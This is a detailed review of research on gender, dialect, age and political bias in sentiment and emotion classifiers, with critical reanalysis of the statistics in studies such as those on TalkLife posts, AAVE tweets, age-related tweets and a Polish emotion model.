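Smirnov and colleagues suspected that the gap begins with annotators who misread men more often than women. To check, they used a dataset that records both the writer's emotion and the readers' guesses. For *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019) had asked people in Britain and Ireland to complete sentences such as "I felt joy when…" for seven emotions. They collected 1,001 English descriptions, 423 by men and 578 by women. Five annotators then read each description without the emotion word and chose the emotion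 they thought the writer had most likely felt.

The annotators made errors on men's texts about 27.8% of the time and on women's texts about 23.6% of the time. Smirnov and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for this difference, but their calculation treats the five guesses about each text as independent. With one majority label per text, the error rates are 23.4% and 18.2%, and the p-value is 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

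The mix of emotions does not explain the gap. Shame and disgust, the emotions annotators found hardest to recognise, make up 27% of the men's texts and 30% of the women's, which should have made the women's texts slightly harder. Length alone is also unlikely to explain it. Troiano and colleagues' German descriptions were only about half as long as their English ones, but all five annotators chose the right emotion about as often in German (505 texts) as in English (499).

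Readers therefore seem to find men's emotions somewhat harder to recognise, as the labelling explanation requires. But the comparison does not prove that models learned the gap from readers. Men's texts may contain fewer clues, which would cause both people and models to make mistakes. Nobody in this comparison trained a model on the annotators' labels. The task also differed. Many of the annotators' mistakes were confusions of shame with guilt, which would not count as valence errors in the TalkLife study.

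Another result from Troiano and colleagues supports the idea that some texts are hard for everyone. They trained a simple classifier on an older collection of students' accounts of their own emotions, then tested it on the English descriptions. Its training data included none of the annotators' labels, yet it did worst on much the same emotions as they did (a rank correlation of 0.75). The result covers only seven emotions and doesn't compare the two sexes, but it shows that people and a model can independently make errors on the same texts.

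The TalkLife study contains stronger evidence that annotators are not the whole cause. Aroyehun, Malik and colleagues (2023) had trained one of its six classifiers, LEIA, on more than 6 million posts from Vent, another platform for sharing feelings. The writers had tagged these posts themselves, so no outside annotator was involved, yet LEIA still made significantly more positive and negative valence errors on men's posts than on women's. The gap also appeared in VADER, whose annotators rated single words and so could not have misread men's posts.

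Two earlier studies by Mike Thelwall, published in 2018, reached similar conclusions from hotel and restaurant reviews that British people had written on TripAdvisor. *Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018) tested a lexicon-based tool and found that men's sentiment was harder to detect because it was less explicit. Adapting the tool to each gender did not solve the problem.

In the other study, *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, Thelwall (2018) trained classifiers on reviewers' own ratings, so the labels again involved no annotators. Thelwall inferred gender from first names, took at most one review per person, and used equal numbers of reviews at each of the five ratings, so that a difference in how often men and women give top marks could not affect the result. With 4,000 training reviews of three-star hotels by both sexes, the predicted ratings correlated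 at about 0.78 with women's actual ratings and 0.76 with men's.

Thelwall also trained separate classifiers on men's and women's reviews. Those trained on men's reviews often did slightly better on men's reviews than those trained on women's, but this did not close the gap, so a shortage of men's reviews is unlikely to be the cause. Training on twice as many reviews, written by both sexes, always helped more than training on one sex alone.

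These results suggest that much of the gender gap comes from the texts. Annotators could still widen it. Training the same classifier once on the writers' tags and once on readers' labels would show how much they add.

### How the gap can imitate a change in mood

Many researchers use classifiers to compare groups or periods. If the share of negative posts rose from 20% to 30%, they would report a relative increase of 50%. Smirnov and colleagues calculated how large an increase could appear only because the classifier misses more of what men express than of what women express, which they call the bias attribution factor.

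Suppose the same share *f* of women's and men's posts expresses an emotion. The classifier misses a fraction *e* of those posts when women wrote them, and *e* + *d* when men did. It therefore detects the emotion in *f*(1 − *e*) of the women's posts and in *f*(1 − (*e* + *d*)) of the men's. The relative difference between the two is

*k* = *f*(1 − *e*) / *f*(1 − (*e* + *d*)) − 1 = (1 − *e*) / (1 − (*e* + *d*)) − 1

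The true share *f* cancels out. If the classifier misses 30% of the women's sad posts and 35% of the men's, then *e* is 0.30, *d* is 0.05, and *k* is 0.70/0.65 − 1, or 7.7%. If 20% of each sex's posts are sad, for example, the classifier finds sadness in 14% of the women's posts and 13% of the men's. A researcher would wrongly conclude that women are 7.7% more likely than men to write a sad post.

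On TalkLife, the factor was above 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag, with a maximum of about 50%. The table gives the average over all models for eight of the 16 tags.

| Mood tag | Average bias attribution factor (%) |
|---|---|
| Excited | 23.7 |
| Furious | 16.6 |
| Lonely | 15.5 |
| Anxious | 12.4 |
| Happy | 9.7 |
| Sad | 8.6 |
| Angry | 5.3 |
| Annoyed | 3.8 |

For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues cite research that found a 20% rise in anxiety on social media after the election of a prime minister in Spain and a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

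The factor describes an extreme case because it compares an all-female group with an all-male one. If the share of women on a platform rises from 50% to 60%, the classifier in the example detects 68% of the emotional posts instead of 67.5%, so emotional posts appear to increase by only 0.7%. The gender gap is therefore a minor problem when following one stable platform from day to day, but a larger one when comparing a mostly female forum with a mostly male one.

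The formula also leaves out false positives, which usually make the relative difference smaller. If the classifier in the example mislabels 10% of the posts that are not sad, for both women and men, it labels 22% of women's posts and 21% of men's as sad. The relative difference is then 4.8% instead of 7.7%.

The ranking of mood tags also needs care, because the same gap of five percentage points produces a larger factor when the classifier misses more posts overall. If it misses 60% of women's posts and 65% of men's, the factor is 14.3%. A high factor may therefore partly reflect how hard an emotion is to detect in anyone, whereas Smirnov and colleagues take it as a sign that classifiers particularly struggle to detect that emotion in men.

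### Anger in African American Vernacular English

African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. In "They be the real troublemakers", for example, "be" marks a habitual state. Not all African Americans speak AAVE, and some other people use parts of it. General American English (GAE) is American English without noticeable ethnic or regional markers.

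Outsiders can misread AAVE even when they know every word. "You're a fool" may sound like an insult to a white reader but is often friendly banter among African Americans. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, therefore evaluated emotion models on AAVE tweets using labels from African American AAVE speakers. These labels still come from readers rather than the writers, but the readers know how people use the dialect.

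Dorn and colleagues started with 2.7 million tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014. For each tweet, a program looked for features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), such as "ain't" or a missing "is" ("She a nurse"), scored each feature from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores. Tweets with high averages were more common in areas with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.68). They then selected 875 tweets, about half of them with high scores, and had annotators rate seven emotions in each as absent, slight or strong.

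The clearest result is that SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, had a false positive rate of 60% for anger in AAVE tweets, compared with 25% in GAE tweets, when judged against the labels. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this 35-point gap. Even if only 100 tweets in each dialect had no anger label, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 13 percentage points.

These rates depend partly on the cut-off for SpanEmo's scores. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever its score was 0.05 or higher. At this low cut-off, the model found 91% of the tweets labelled angry, but only about half of the tweets it marked as angry had that label. A higher cut-off would reduce false positives in both dialects and might change the gap between them.

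Other models had the same problem. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly found anger 2.8 times as often in AAVE as in GAE, and disgust 2.9 times as often. A RoBERTa classifier had ratios of 2.3 for anger and 2.5 for disgust. GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in AAVE tweets as in GAE tweets. It made fewer errors than SpanEmo, though. Its overall false positive rate for anger was 12%, against 37% for SpanEmo, and it missed joy in about 9% of the tweets that expressed it.

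Dorn and colleagues also tested Latimer, a version of the GPT model with further training on texts such as oral histories and community publications. Its ratio was 2.6 instead of 2.8 for false anger, 2.3 instead of 2.9 for disgust, and 3.5 instead of 4.0 for missed joy. The researchers conclude that more inclusive training makes the model fairer. The improvements are small, and the models' answers are partly random, so a new sample of tweets might not show them.

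Two other language models, Llama 3.1 and a small version of DeepSeek, matched human judgments barely better than chance, so their errors provide little evidence about dialect. Giving the language models worked examples or asking them to reason step by step barely changed their accuracy.

Averaging over emotions would have hidden the bias. SpanEmo's average precision was 33% on all the tweets and 35% on those in AAVE. This average combines false predictions of anger, which were more common in AAVE, with false predictions of joy, which the best models made more often in GAE.

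### Swearing, spelling and neighbourhoods

Swearing may be part of the explanation. The features that Dorn and colleagues used to recognise AAVE include forms of the n-word, which many Black speakers use without hostility, and phrases such as "I divorced his ass", where "his ass" means "him". The researchers estimated how strongly each feature predicted the labels of each annotator and model, then averaged the sizes of the significant effects. For the n-word, the average was 0.17 among AAVE speakers, 0.29 among the other annotators and 0.20 among the models. For phrases with "ass", the averages were 0.17, 0.21 and 0.24 respectively.

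Swearing seems to explain SpanEmo's labels better than GPT-4o-mini's. Together, the dialect features accounted for 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels, compared with 17% for GPT-4o-mini and 20% for the AAVE speakers, whose labels counted as correct. GPT-4o-mini's labels were therefore no more closely related to these features than the speakers' own, yet it still labeled too much AAVE text as angry.

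Because these phrases raise a tweet's AAVE score, the AAVE half of the sample probably contains more swearing than the GAE half. The 35-point gap therefore combines the effects of swearing and dialect. Comparing AAVE and GAE tweets with similar amounts of swearing would separate the two. The distinction may matter little to an AAVE speaker, since the classifier makes the mistake either way, but a developer needs it to know what to fix.

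Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found related problems in other tools. On a scale from −1 to 1, the sentiment classifier Flair gave "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" a score of 0.98. A version with a form of the n-word in place of "friends" and the spellings "neva" and "ina" scored −0.73. Respelling alone had a much smaller effect in another example, with "I can't forget you" scoring 1.00 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.91. VADER rated all of these sentences neutral, which avoids the bias but misses any feeling in them.

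Resende and colleagues then counted African American expressions in tweets, YouTube film reviews and two sets of recorded interviews, and ran six sentiment and toxicity tools on the texts. Most tools rated texts with more of these expressions as more negative or more toxic, even after the researchers allowed for grammar and vocabulary. The effect was stronger in the online texts than in the interviews. This supports Dorn and colleagues' finding with different data, although it concerns how negative or toxic the scores were, not whether they matched a set of emotion labels.

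Dorn and colleagues also ran the models on the full set of tweets and compared the results with census data. Neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents had more predicted anger (*r* = 0.27) and slightly less predicted joy (*r* = −0.10). Neighbourhoods with a larger share of white residents had less predicted anger, and this correlation was stronger (*r* = −0.51).

A correlation of 0.27 means the share of African American residents accounts for about 7% of the variation in predicted anger between neighbourhoods. It is not separate evidence of bias, because nobody labelled these tweets and people in some neighbourhoods may have written angrier ones. The figure is also a median across models that include Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek, which performed poorly on the labelled sample. Still, a researcher who mapped public mood with these models would find more anger in Black neighbourhoods,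 and at least part of that pattern could come from the errors on AAVE.

### Weak points in the dialect labels

Only three of the twelve annotators were African American AAVE speakers, and they alone decided the correct labels for the AAVE tweets. About a quarter of those tweets had a label from one person, and the rest had labels from two. The GAE tweets had 3.4 annotators on average, from all backgrounds. Four of the annotators also helped write the study and may have known what it was meant to test.

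Unequal numbers of annotators can create a gap by themselves. Dorn and colleagues describe a rule that counts an emotion as present if two annotators see it slightly or one sees it strongly. Suppose each annotator has a 10% chance of seeing strong anger in an ambiguous tweet. The chance that at least one does rises to 19% with two annotators and 27% with three. With more annotators, ambiguous GAE tweets would get an anger label more often, so fewer of a model's anger predictions on them would count as false positives. The researchers also describe taking the most common answer, which would not have this effect, although labels based on one or two answers are still noisier than those based on three or four.

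For anger, the difference in who labelled the tweets has the opposite effect. The AAVE speakers generally saw more anger than the other annotators did, in both dialects. If they alone had labelled the GAE tweets too, more of those tweets would probably have had an anger label, so the models would have made fewer false positives on them and the gap between the dialects would have been larger. Nobody can tell which of these effects is stronger without a sample in which the same people label both dialects.

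Agreement among all the annotators was low (kappa 0.32), but the three AAVE speakers agreed well with one another on anger (0.71) and less well on joy (0.50). The labels behind the finding about false anger are therefore more reliable than those behind the finding about missed joy.

The link to annotators in the training data is weaker. Outsiders in this study marked anger less often than AAVE speakers did, even in AAVE tweets, which counts against the explanation that models learned to read AAVE as angry from outsiders' labels. The explanation fits disgust better, since outsiders saw more of it in AAVE than the speakers did. The models also agreed more with outsiders than with AAVE speakers on joy, anger and disgust. They could have learned this from outsiders' labels, but also from pretraining texts in which swear words mostly accompany hostility.

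### Emotion software for faces

Commercial software that reads emotions from faces has shown a similar bias. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) compared two services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on portraits of professional basketball players. According to Rhue's article in The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players on average across 400 photos, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. Face++ gave Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward almost equal smile scores (48.7 and 48.1 out of 100), but rated Collison, who is Black, 27% angry and Hayward, who is white, 0.13% angry. The gap in Face++ remained at every degree of smiling, while the one in Microsoft's service disappeared as the smiles widened. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for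 facial recognition*, Microsoft announced that it would stop offering emotion recognition to new customers in June 2022 and to existing ones a year later, except in tools for people with disabilities. It cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotion, and the unreliable link between expressions and feelings across groups, but did not mention Rhue's study. Face++'s *Face Attributes* and Google Cloud's *Detecting faces* still list emotion detection as a feature. Amazon's service still returns labels such as "angry", although AWS tells customers in *Emotion* not to treat them as a person's inner state or use them in ways that break the European Union's AI Act.

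## Age bias and the experiment that removed age-related tweets

Researchers have studied age bias much less than gender or racial bias. The main study of it, *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), tested 15 sentiment tools and then retrained a classifier without the tweets that contained "old" or "young". It was probably the first study to trace a social bias in a sentiment classifier to one part of its training data.

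### Swapping "old" for "young"

The test sentences came from a community of older bloggers, many of whom write against negative views of ageing. Díaz and colleagues sampled sentences containing "old" from 4,151 posts and 64,283 comments. They dropped sentences in which the word did not describe people ("old movie") and sentences with complicated grammar, which left 121. They made a second version of each with "young", "younger" or "youngest". The sentence beginning "This old guy was 3 or 4 feet from the tide line" is neither praise nor complaint, but it scored as less positive than the version with "young".

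The tools were nine word lists, two trained classifiers and four hybrids, and each rated every sentence negative, neutral or positive. Díaz and colleagues report that sentences with "young" were 66% more likely to be rated positive.

That figure is the change in the ratio of positive to neutral ratings, which rose by a factor of 1.66 (95% interval 1.30 to 2.11). The share of positive ratings rose less. The study's other coefficients imply an increase from about 31% to 44%, a relative increase of 42%.

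The 66% also applies only to lexicon-based tools whose makers had tested them on texts other than social media. For tools that learn from examples, the regression multiplies the effect by 0.59, which reduces it from 1.66 to 0.98 and removes the advantage of "young". The coefficients do not support the claim in the study's introduction that tools tested on social media were more biased. Those tools rated fewer sentences positive whichever word the sentences contained, and the advantage of "young" was, if anything, slightly smaller.

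When tested individually, only four of the 15 tools rated "young" sentences positive significantly more often than "old" ones, and three of those four were lexicon-based. With EmoLex, a word list, replacing "old" with "young" multiplied the ratio of positive to neutral ratings by 3.18. In a tool that simply adds up word scores, this swap can change the rating only if the list scores the two words differently, so the bias did not come from sentences about older people. The other 11 tools may still have a modest bias that 121 sentence pairs were too few to detect.

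### Adjectives with an older or younger slant

Díaz and colleagues next tested words that are only loosely associated with age. Because word vectors are lists of numbers, the researchers could subtract the vector for "old" from the vector for "stubborn", add the vector for "young", and look up the nearest word. In one set of vectors, this gave "courageous". Subtracting "young" and adding "old" instead gave "obstinate". For "unique", the younger version was "innovative" and the older one was "distinctive".

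The researchers did this for the 500 most common English adjectives in ten sets of GloVe vectors. As a control, they took the word closest to each original adjective. They put all the resulting words into three templates, such as "The ADJECTIVE woman wrote an amazing novel", which gave 135,000 sentences and just over two million ratings.

The effects were much smaller than in the first test. Compared with the control words, the ratio of positive to neutral ratings was 9% higher for the younger adjectives and 9% lower for the older ones. The ratio of negative to neutral ratings was 6% lower for the younger adjectives and 3% higher for the older ones. Vectors trained on Twitter produced the largest differences and those trained on Wikipedia the smallest, but the vectors also differed in their number of dimensions.

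This is evidence of bias in the vectors more than in the sentiment tools. "Courageous" is more positive than "obstinate", so a good tool should score the two differently. The vectors are biased because they associate youth with the more flattering word. A classifier built on such vectors could inherit that association, as Speer's did with names.

### Retraining without the age-related tweets

To find out where a classifier's bias comes from, Díaz and colleagues needed training data they could change. They used the more than one million tweets behind Sentiment140, one of the 15 tools. Each tweet was automatically labeled positive or negative based on its emoticon, and Hugging Face's description of the dataset calls these labels "noisy". Sentiment140 had shown no significant bias in the first test, so the researchers made the new test more sensitive by using 169 pairs of sentences and measuring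 sentiment as probabilities instead of categories.

The researchers trained three classifiers of the same kind: one on all the tweets, one on the 13,781 tweets that contained "old" or "young", and one on the rest. The table gives the average probability that a test sentence is positive, and how many more of the 169 sentences each classifier rated positive after the swap to "young".

| Training tweets | With "young" | With "old" | Gap | Extra positive sentences |
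|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.587 | 0.520 | 0.067 | 23 |
| Only those with "old" or "young" | 0.516 | 0.449 | 0.067 | 41 |
| All the others | 0.567 | 0.561 | 0.006 | 2 |

Díaz and colleagues had set out how they would interpret each possible result. If the gap was largest when the training data included the age-related tweets, they would attribute it to those tweets' labels. If it was largest without them, the likely cause would be a shortage of examples about age. If removing them made no difference, the bias would have come from tweets on other subjects. The gap almost vanished without the age-related tweets, so they attributed it to the labels.

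However, this kind of classifier could hardly have given any other result. It ignores word order and learns one weight per word. The probability that a sentence is positive is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

where *s* is a constant plus the weights of the words in the sentence. Replacing "old" with "young" therefore changes *s* only by the difference between two weights. Training sets the weight of "old" so that, very nearly,

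sum of (label − *p*) over all training tweets containing "old" = 0

where the label is 1 for a happy emoticon and 0 for a sad one. Suppose 43% of the tweets with "old" have a happy emoticon, but their other words would lead the model to expect 50%. Training then lowers the weight of "old" until the predictions for these tweets average 43%.

Tweets without "old" do not enter that sum. After the researchers deleted every tweet with "old" or "young", the classifier had no weight for either word, so it had to give the same score to two versions of a sentence that differed only in those words. The remaining gap of 0.006 probably comes from forms such as "older" and "younger", if the filter left those tweets in. Neither a shortage of examples about age nor a skew in tweets on other subjects could have produced a gap.

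The experiment shows that about 1% of the training data can account for a word's entire effect on a classifier's output. It would be more informative with a pretrained model, which already associates "old" with other words before it is trained on any labels. If such a model still favoured "young" after the removal, the bias would have to come from pretraining or from the other tweets. Díaz and colleagues warn in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2019), the short version of the study, that removing tweets may not work for models that take word order into account.

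The gap in the first two classifiers is probably more certain than its reported p-value of 0.003 suggests. All three 95% intervals are equally wide (0.023 to 0.111 for the first classifier, −0.038 to 0.050 for the third). Separate paired tests would probably not give equal widths, because the third classifier should score nearly all its pairs identically, which would make its interval very narrow. Díaz and colleagues seem to have used one pooled estimate of error, which hides how consistently the first two classifiers favoured "young".

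### What the emoticons measured

The labels on these tweets come from the writers' own emoticons, not from annotators. An emoticon shows the mood the writer chose to convey, so someone who writes "my old dog died" with a sad face has labelled the tweet correctly. If people often use "old" when something sad has happened, the bias comes from the mix of texts and not from wrong labels. Prejudice can also introduce bias, for example when a writer adds an angry face to a complaint about old drivers, but deleting the age-related tweets removes both kinds of bias together.

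Many of the deleted tweets may not have been about people. The researchers had excluded phrases like "old movie" from the test sentences, but not from the training tweets. To check whether this mattered, they trained another classifier on 1,550 tweets with phrases such as "young man" and "older people". They report in a footnote that its outputs were similar, but give no figures. Tweets about old things are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, the check cannot show whether the tweets about old people expressed contempt for them or grief or worry about them.

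To test whether the gap comes from the labels or the texts, annotators could label the same tweets without seeing the emoticons, and the classifier could be retrained on their labels. If the gap stayed the same, it would probably come from the texts. Díaz and colleagues later collected a human-labelled dataset on ageing, but it contains different tweets, so it can't be used to test this directly.

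Díaz and colleagues suggest that classifiers picked up age bias because mostly younger people write on social media. This is plausible, but the study did not record the age of anyone who wrote a training tweet. The researchers also point out that older people can absorb negative views of ageing, so text from older writers might produce the same bias.

### Later tests on text

There is little later evidence on age and sentiment. *BTC-SAM*, which used a language model to write test sentences, included versions of each age sentence about teenagers, middle-aged people and elderly people. It counted a failure when any two versions' scores differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 14 sentiment and emotion models from Hugging Face, the failure rate for age averaged 11%, ranging from 2.3% for a model trained on tweets to 23.2%.

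The average for gender was only 5.8%, but this does not mean that age bias was twice as common, because an age test compares three versions of a sentence instead of two and so has more chances to fail. The rate also depends on who writes the sentences. On two older sets of test sentences, *BTC-SAM* found age failure rates of 13.1% and 4%. It does not report which age group the models favoured. Some of its sentences are also odd. One puts a "teenager couple" on a porch in a scene from "a bygone era", so changing the age changes how well the sentence fits together.

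*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* tested two RoBERTa-based sentiment classifiers for age bias, using 60 templates. The evidence that age affected the results was weak for the classifier with two categories (p = 0.049, which would not survive a correction for the study's eight tests) but strong for the one that also had a neutral category (p = 0.00000005). Again, the results do not show the direction of the difference, so neither study can confirm that current classifiers rate older people more negatively.

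The survey *Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that sentiment models "might" misread older writers as less enthusiastic, but it does not measure this error. The error would be a bias based on who wrote the text. Testing for it would require texts by writers of known ages who had labelled their own feelings, as TalkLife's users did for the gender comparison.

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) instead scored texts written by language models, on a scale from −1 to 1. Of all the age groups, Baby Boomers had the highest median score in texts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.14) and the lowest in texts by Command R+ (0.11). These differences are small and go in opposite directions for the two models, and the tool that scored the texts may have had an age bias of its own.

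### What models assume about older viewers

Models' answers lean more consistently in one direction when they are asked to answer as an older person. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) had 17 models that accept images rate the pleasantness of 900 pictures on a scale from 1 to 7. When told to answer as an older adult, 16 of the models gave lower ratings on average than when told to answer as a young adult. The difference was significant for 13 models but never larger than 0.23 points.

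On 54 pictures with sensitive content that people still found pleasant, the models' ratings fell by 0.85 points under the older persona, while older participants rated the pictures 0.44 points higher than younger ones did. Without any mention of age, the same models matched average human ratings closely (a typical correlation of 0.89), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

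Only 41 of the 822 participants were 60 or older, and the 95% interval for that 0.44-point difference runs from 0.10 to 0.86, so its direction is more reliable than its size. The models' predictions of which pictures older people would rate differently correlated with one another (0.43 on average), but hardly at all with the actual age differences. The models seem to share a stereotype, which could come from similar pretraining data, although Ridoy and colleagues did not test its source.

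### Older faces

Evidence of higher error rates for older people is much stronger for faces than for text. In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, Kim, Bryant and colleagues (2021) tested services from Amazon, Microsoft, Face++ and Sighthound on posed photographs of 171 adults from the FACES collection. All four services were most accurate on people aged 19 to 31 and least accurate on those aged 69 to 80, for whom none exceeded 68% accuracy.

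People also find expressions harder to recognize on older faces. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) used the same photographs to test five freely available models, whose accuracy was 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points lower on older faces than on young ones. Human raters' accuracy fell by 8.6 points, from 85% to 76%. Wang concludes that most of the gap is due to the models, but the overall figures do not quite support this. When people and models choose from the same six expressions, the human gap is between half and three-quarters as large as the models'.

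The evidence of age bias is stronger for particular expressions. Two of the models were trained on AffectNet, a collection of web photographs labelled by annotators. They recognised over 90% of young people's neutral faces but only about 31% of older people's, and classified 62% of the older neutral faces as sad or angry. Human raters were only 11 percentage points less accurate on older people's neutral faces than on young people's. In a care home, such a model would regularly report distress in residents who were at rest.

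Wang then froze most of each model and retrained only its final layer on photographs from FACES. A gap of 11 to 21 points remained when the training set contained 36 young people, but the gap was at most about 4 points when it contained 36 older people instead. The earlier layers therefore already contained the information needed to interpret older faces, and the size of the gap depended on the age of the people in the training photographs.

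Older people are rare in such collections. Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, examined 92 face datasets. Only 24 recorded anything about age, and only five documented that they included people over 65. This shortage may cause some of the errors, but AffectNet's annotators may also have mislabelled lined, resting faces, since people recognise neutral expressions less well on older faces. Relabelling AffectNet's older faces and retraining the models would show how much such mistakes contribute, but AffectNet does not record anyone's age.

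## Political bias: the audit of a Polish emotion model

The experiment that removed age-related tweets used emoticons as labels and a classifier with no pretraining. In *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on a pretrained emotion model from their own laboratory, which was trained on human labels, and looked for bias about politicians. They concluded that the model had learned its annotators' political leanings. The audit found clear evidence of bias, but much weaker evidence that the annotators' politics caused it.

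### Training texts and annotators

To build the model, Plisiecki, Flakus and colleagues (*Predicting Emotion Intensity in Polish Political Texts*, 2024) collected about 1.25 million short texts posted since 2019 on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube by journalists, politicians, campaign groups and ordinary users. Most of the texts were emotionally neutral, so the researchers used a word list to favour emotional ones when they picked 10,000 for labelling.

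Twenty psychology students labelled the texts over five weeks for about $120 each. Their average age was 24, and 80% were women. Each student rated 2,500 texts, and each text received five ratings. Students were told to label the emotion they read in the text, not their own reaction to it. For valence, they chose from five pictures ranging from a depressed person to an excited one.

The researchers averaged the five ratings and trained a Polish version of RoBERTa on about 8,000 of the texts. The model's valence scores for texts not used in training correlated at 0.87 with the students' average ratings, a very good result by the usual standard.

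### Scores for 24 politicians

For the audit, Plisiecki and colleagues took the names of 24 politicians from opinion polls about trust. They ran the model on each name by itself, in eight neutral sentences such as "[Name] went to the store to buy groceries", and in eight political sentences such as "[Name] is a staunch supporter of free trade agreements". On a scale from 0 to 100, the names by themselves scored between 42.3 and 56.6.

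The researchers then used a regression to split each score into parts:

score = average for United Right men + party difference + gender difference + unexplained rest

The United Right (Zjednoczona Prawica) is the right-wing coalition that governed Poland until late 2023. The regression gives more weight to politicians who appear more often in the training texts. It excludes two who never appear, leaving 22. The table shows the average score for United Right men and how much each other group differed from it.

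| | Name alone | Neutral sentences | Political sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Right men (average score) | 45.4 | 48.6 | 43.9 |
| Civic Coalition (centre) | +5.8 | +3.7 | +2.3 |
| Third Way (centre-right) | +5.7 | +9.1 | +2.7 |
| Confederation (right to far right) | +6.2 | +8.4 | +2.6 |
| New Left | +3.0 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| Women | +9.8 | +10.1 | +1.9 |
| Variance explained by party and gender | 66% | 52% | 66% |
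| p-value | 0.008 | 0.049 | 0.018 |

All four opposition parties scored higher than the United Right's men in every condition, and three of them scored about 6 points higher on names alone. The gaps were smallest in political sentences, presumably because words such as "opposed" and "support" determine much of the score. These sentences are also the most similar to the text political researchers analyse, so their gap of 2 or 3 points is probably the best estimate of the effect in practice.

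For comparison, the students' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points across texts. A 6-point gap is about a fifth of that, and a 2.5-point gap is about a tenth. Plisiecki and colleagues also report gaps of 1.55 and 1.87 standard deviations, but they divide by the spread between politicians, whose scores differ little because the sentences are otherwise identical. Those figures show how clearly the politicians' scores separate by party rather than how much a name changes a text's score. In the first version of the study, *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models* (Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2024), they accepted that the bias could count as small in some research settings, but warned that even small effects can be mistaken for real findings.

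### What 22 politicians can show

The p-values come from a permutation test, which Biester and colleagues also used to compare men's and women's labels. Plisiecki and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians 100,000 times. For names alone, about 800 of the shuffles produced a link with party and gender at least as strong as the one in the real data (p = 0.008).

A regression with so few cases needs a test like this. With five predictors and 22 politicians, it would explain about 24% of the variance (5/21) on average even if the data were pure noise. The 66% is well above that baseline, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

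However, the result depends on including gender. Party alone explained 49% of the variance in the scores for names (p = 0.051). The researchers added gender because party and gender together fitted best, but choosing predictors by their fit makes a low p-value more likely.

The gender difference is also based on only two women, Elżbieta Witek and Beata Szydło, both from the United Right. Their names alone scored about 55 on average (45.4 + 9.8), higher than the average for any opposition party. The 6-point gap is therefore between the ruling party's men and the opposition's men.

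The number of training texts that mentioned a politician ranged from 0 to 71, and half of the 24 politicians had eight or fewer. The study does not give totals by party, but the regression's standard errors allow an estimate, because a group with more mentions has a smaller error. About 62% of the mentions were of United Right men and 22% of Civic Coalition politicians. The Third Way and the New Left had about 5% each, the Confederation 3%, and the two women 2%. The model learned about the Confederation's politicians from roughly 14 of the 459 texts.

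Only the comparison between the United Right and the Civic Coalition is therefore reasonably reliable. For names alone, the 95% interval for the Civic Coalition's lead runs from 3.1 to 8.6 points. The Confederation's runs from −0.4 to 12.7, so its politicians may not score higher than the United Right's men.

### Deleting 459 texts

To find the source of the bias, Plisiecki and colleagues searched the training set for the politicians' surnames, checked by hand whom each surname referred to, and deleted the 459 texts that mentioned any of the politicians. These made up 5.7% of the 7,999 training texts. The researchers then trained a second model with the same settings.

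| | All training texts | Without the 459 texts |
|---|---|---|
| **Variance explained by party and gender** | | |
| Name alone | 66% | 42% |
| Neutral sentences | 52% | 22% |
| Political sentences | 66% | 10% |
| **Civic Coalition's lead over United Right men** | | |
| Name alone | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Neutral sentences | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Political sentences | 2.3 | 0.8 |

In both kinds of sentences, party and gender now explained no more than they would in random noise. For names alone, they still explained 42% (p = 0.076), and Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that some bias remained. The researchers suggest two sources of this bias. The training set still contained tweets about the former president Lech Kaczyński, twin brother of the most frequently mentioned politician, Jarosław Kaczyński. Pretraining may also have linked some names to unpleasant words.

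The p-values for the sentences after the deletion, 0.101 and 0.202, look too low for such weak fits. In *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction*, Plisiecki (2026) ran the same regression on another model's scores and reported a p-value of 0.793 when party and gender explained 10% of the variance. The discrepancy does not change the conclusion, because none of the results after the deletion is significant.

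Deleting the 459 texts mostly changed the scores of the ruling United Right. Its men's names rose from 45.4 to 49.5, while Civic Coalition names stayed at about 51. The texts had therefore lowered the United Right's scores more than they had raised those of its main rival.

The researchers trained only one model before the deletion and one after, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that bias can vary considerably between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Training several models, some with 459 randomly chosen texts removed instead, would have taken little extra work and shown how much of the change was due to chance. The fall in bias is large and appears in all three conditions, so the deleted texts probably caused most of the bias.

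### Hostile texts or biased labels?

Plisiecki and colleagues think that the annotators rated texts about politicians in line with their own political views, and that the model then learned to link the resulting differences in ratings to the politicians' names. This is plausible, because experiments in Austria and the Netherlands found that a party's name can change how people judge a statement.

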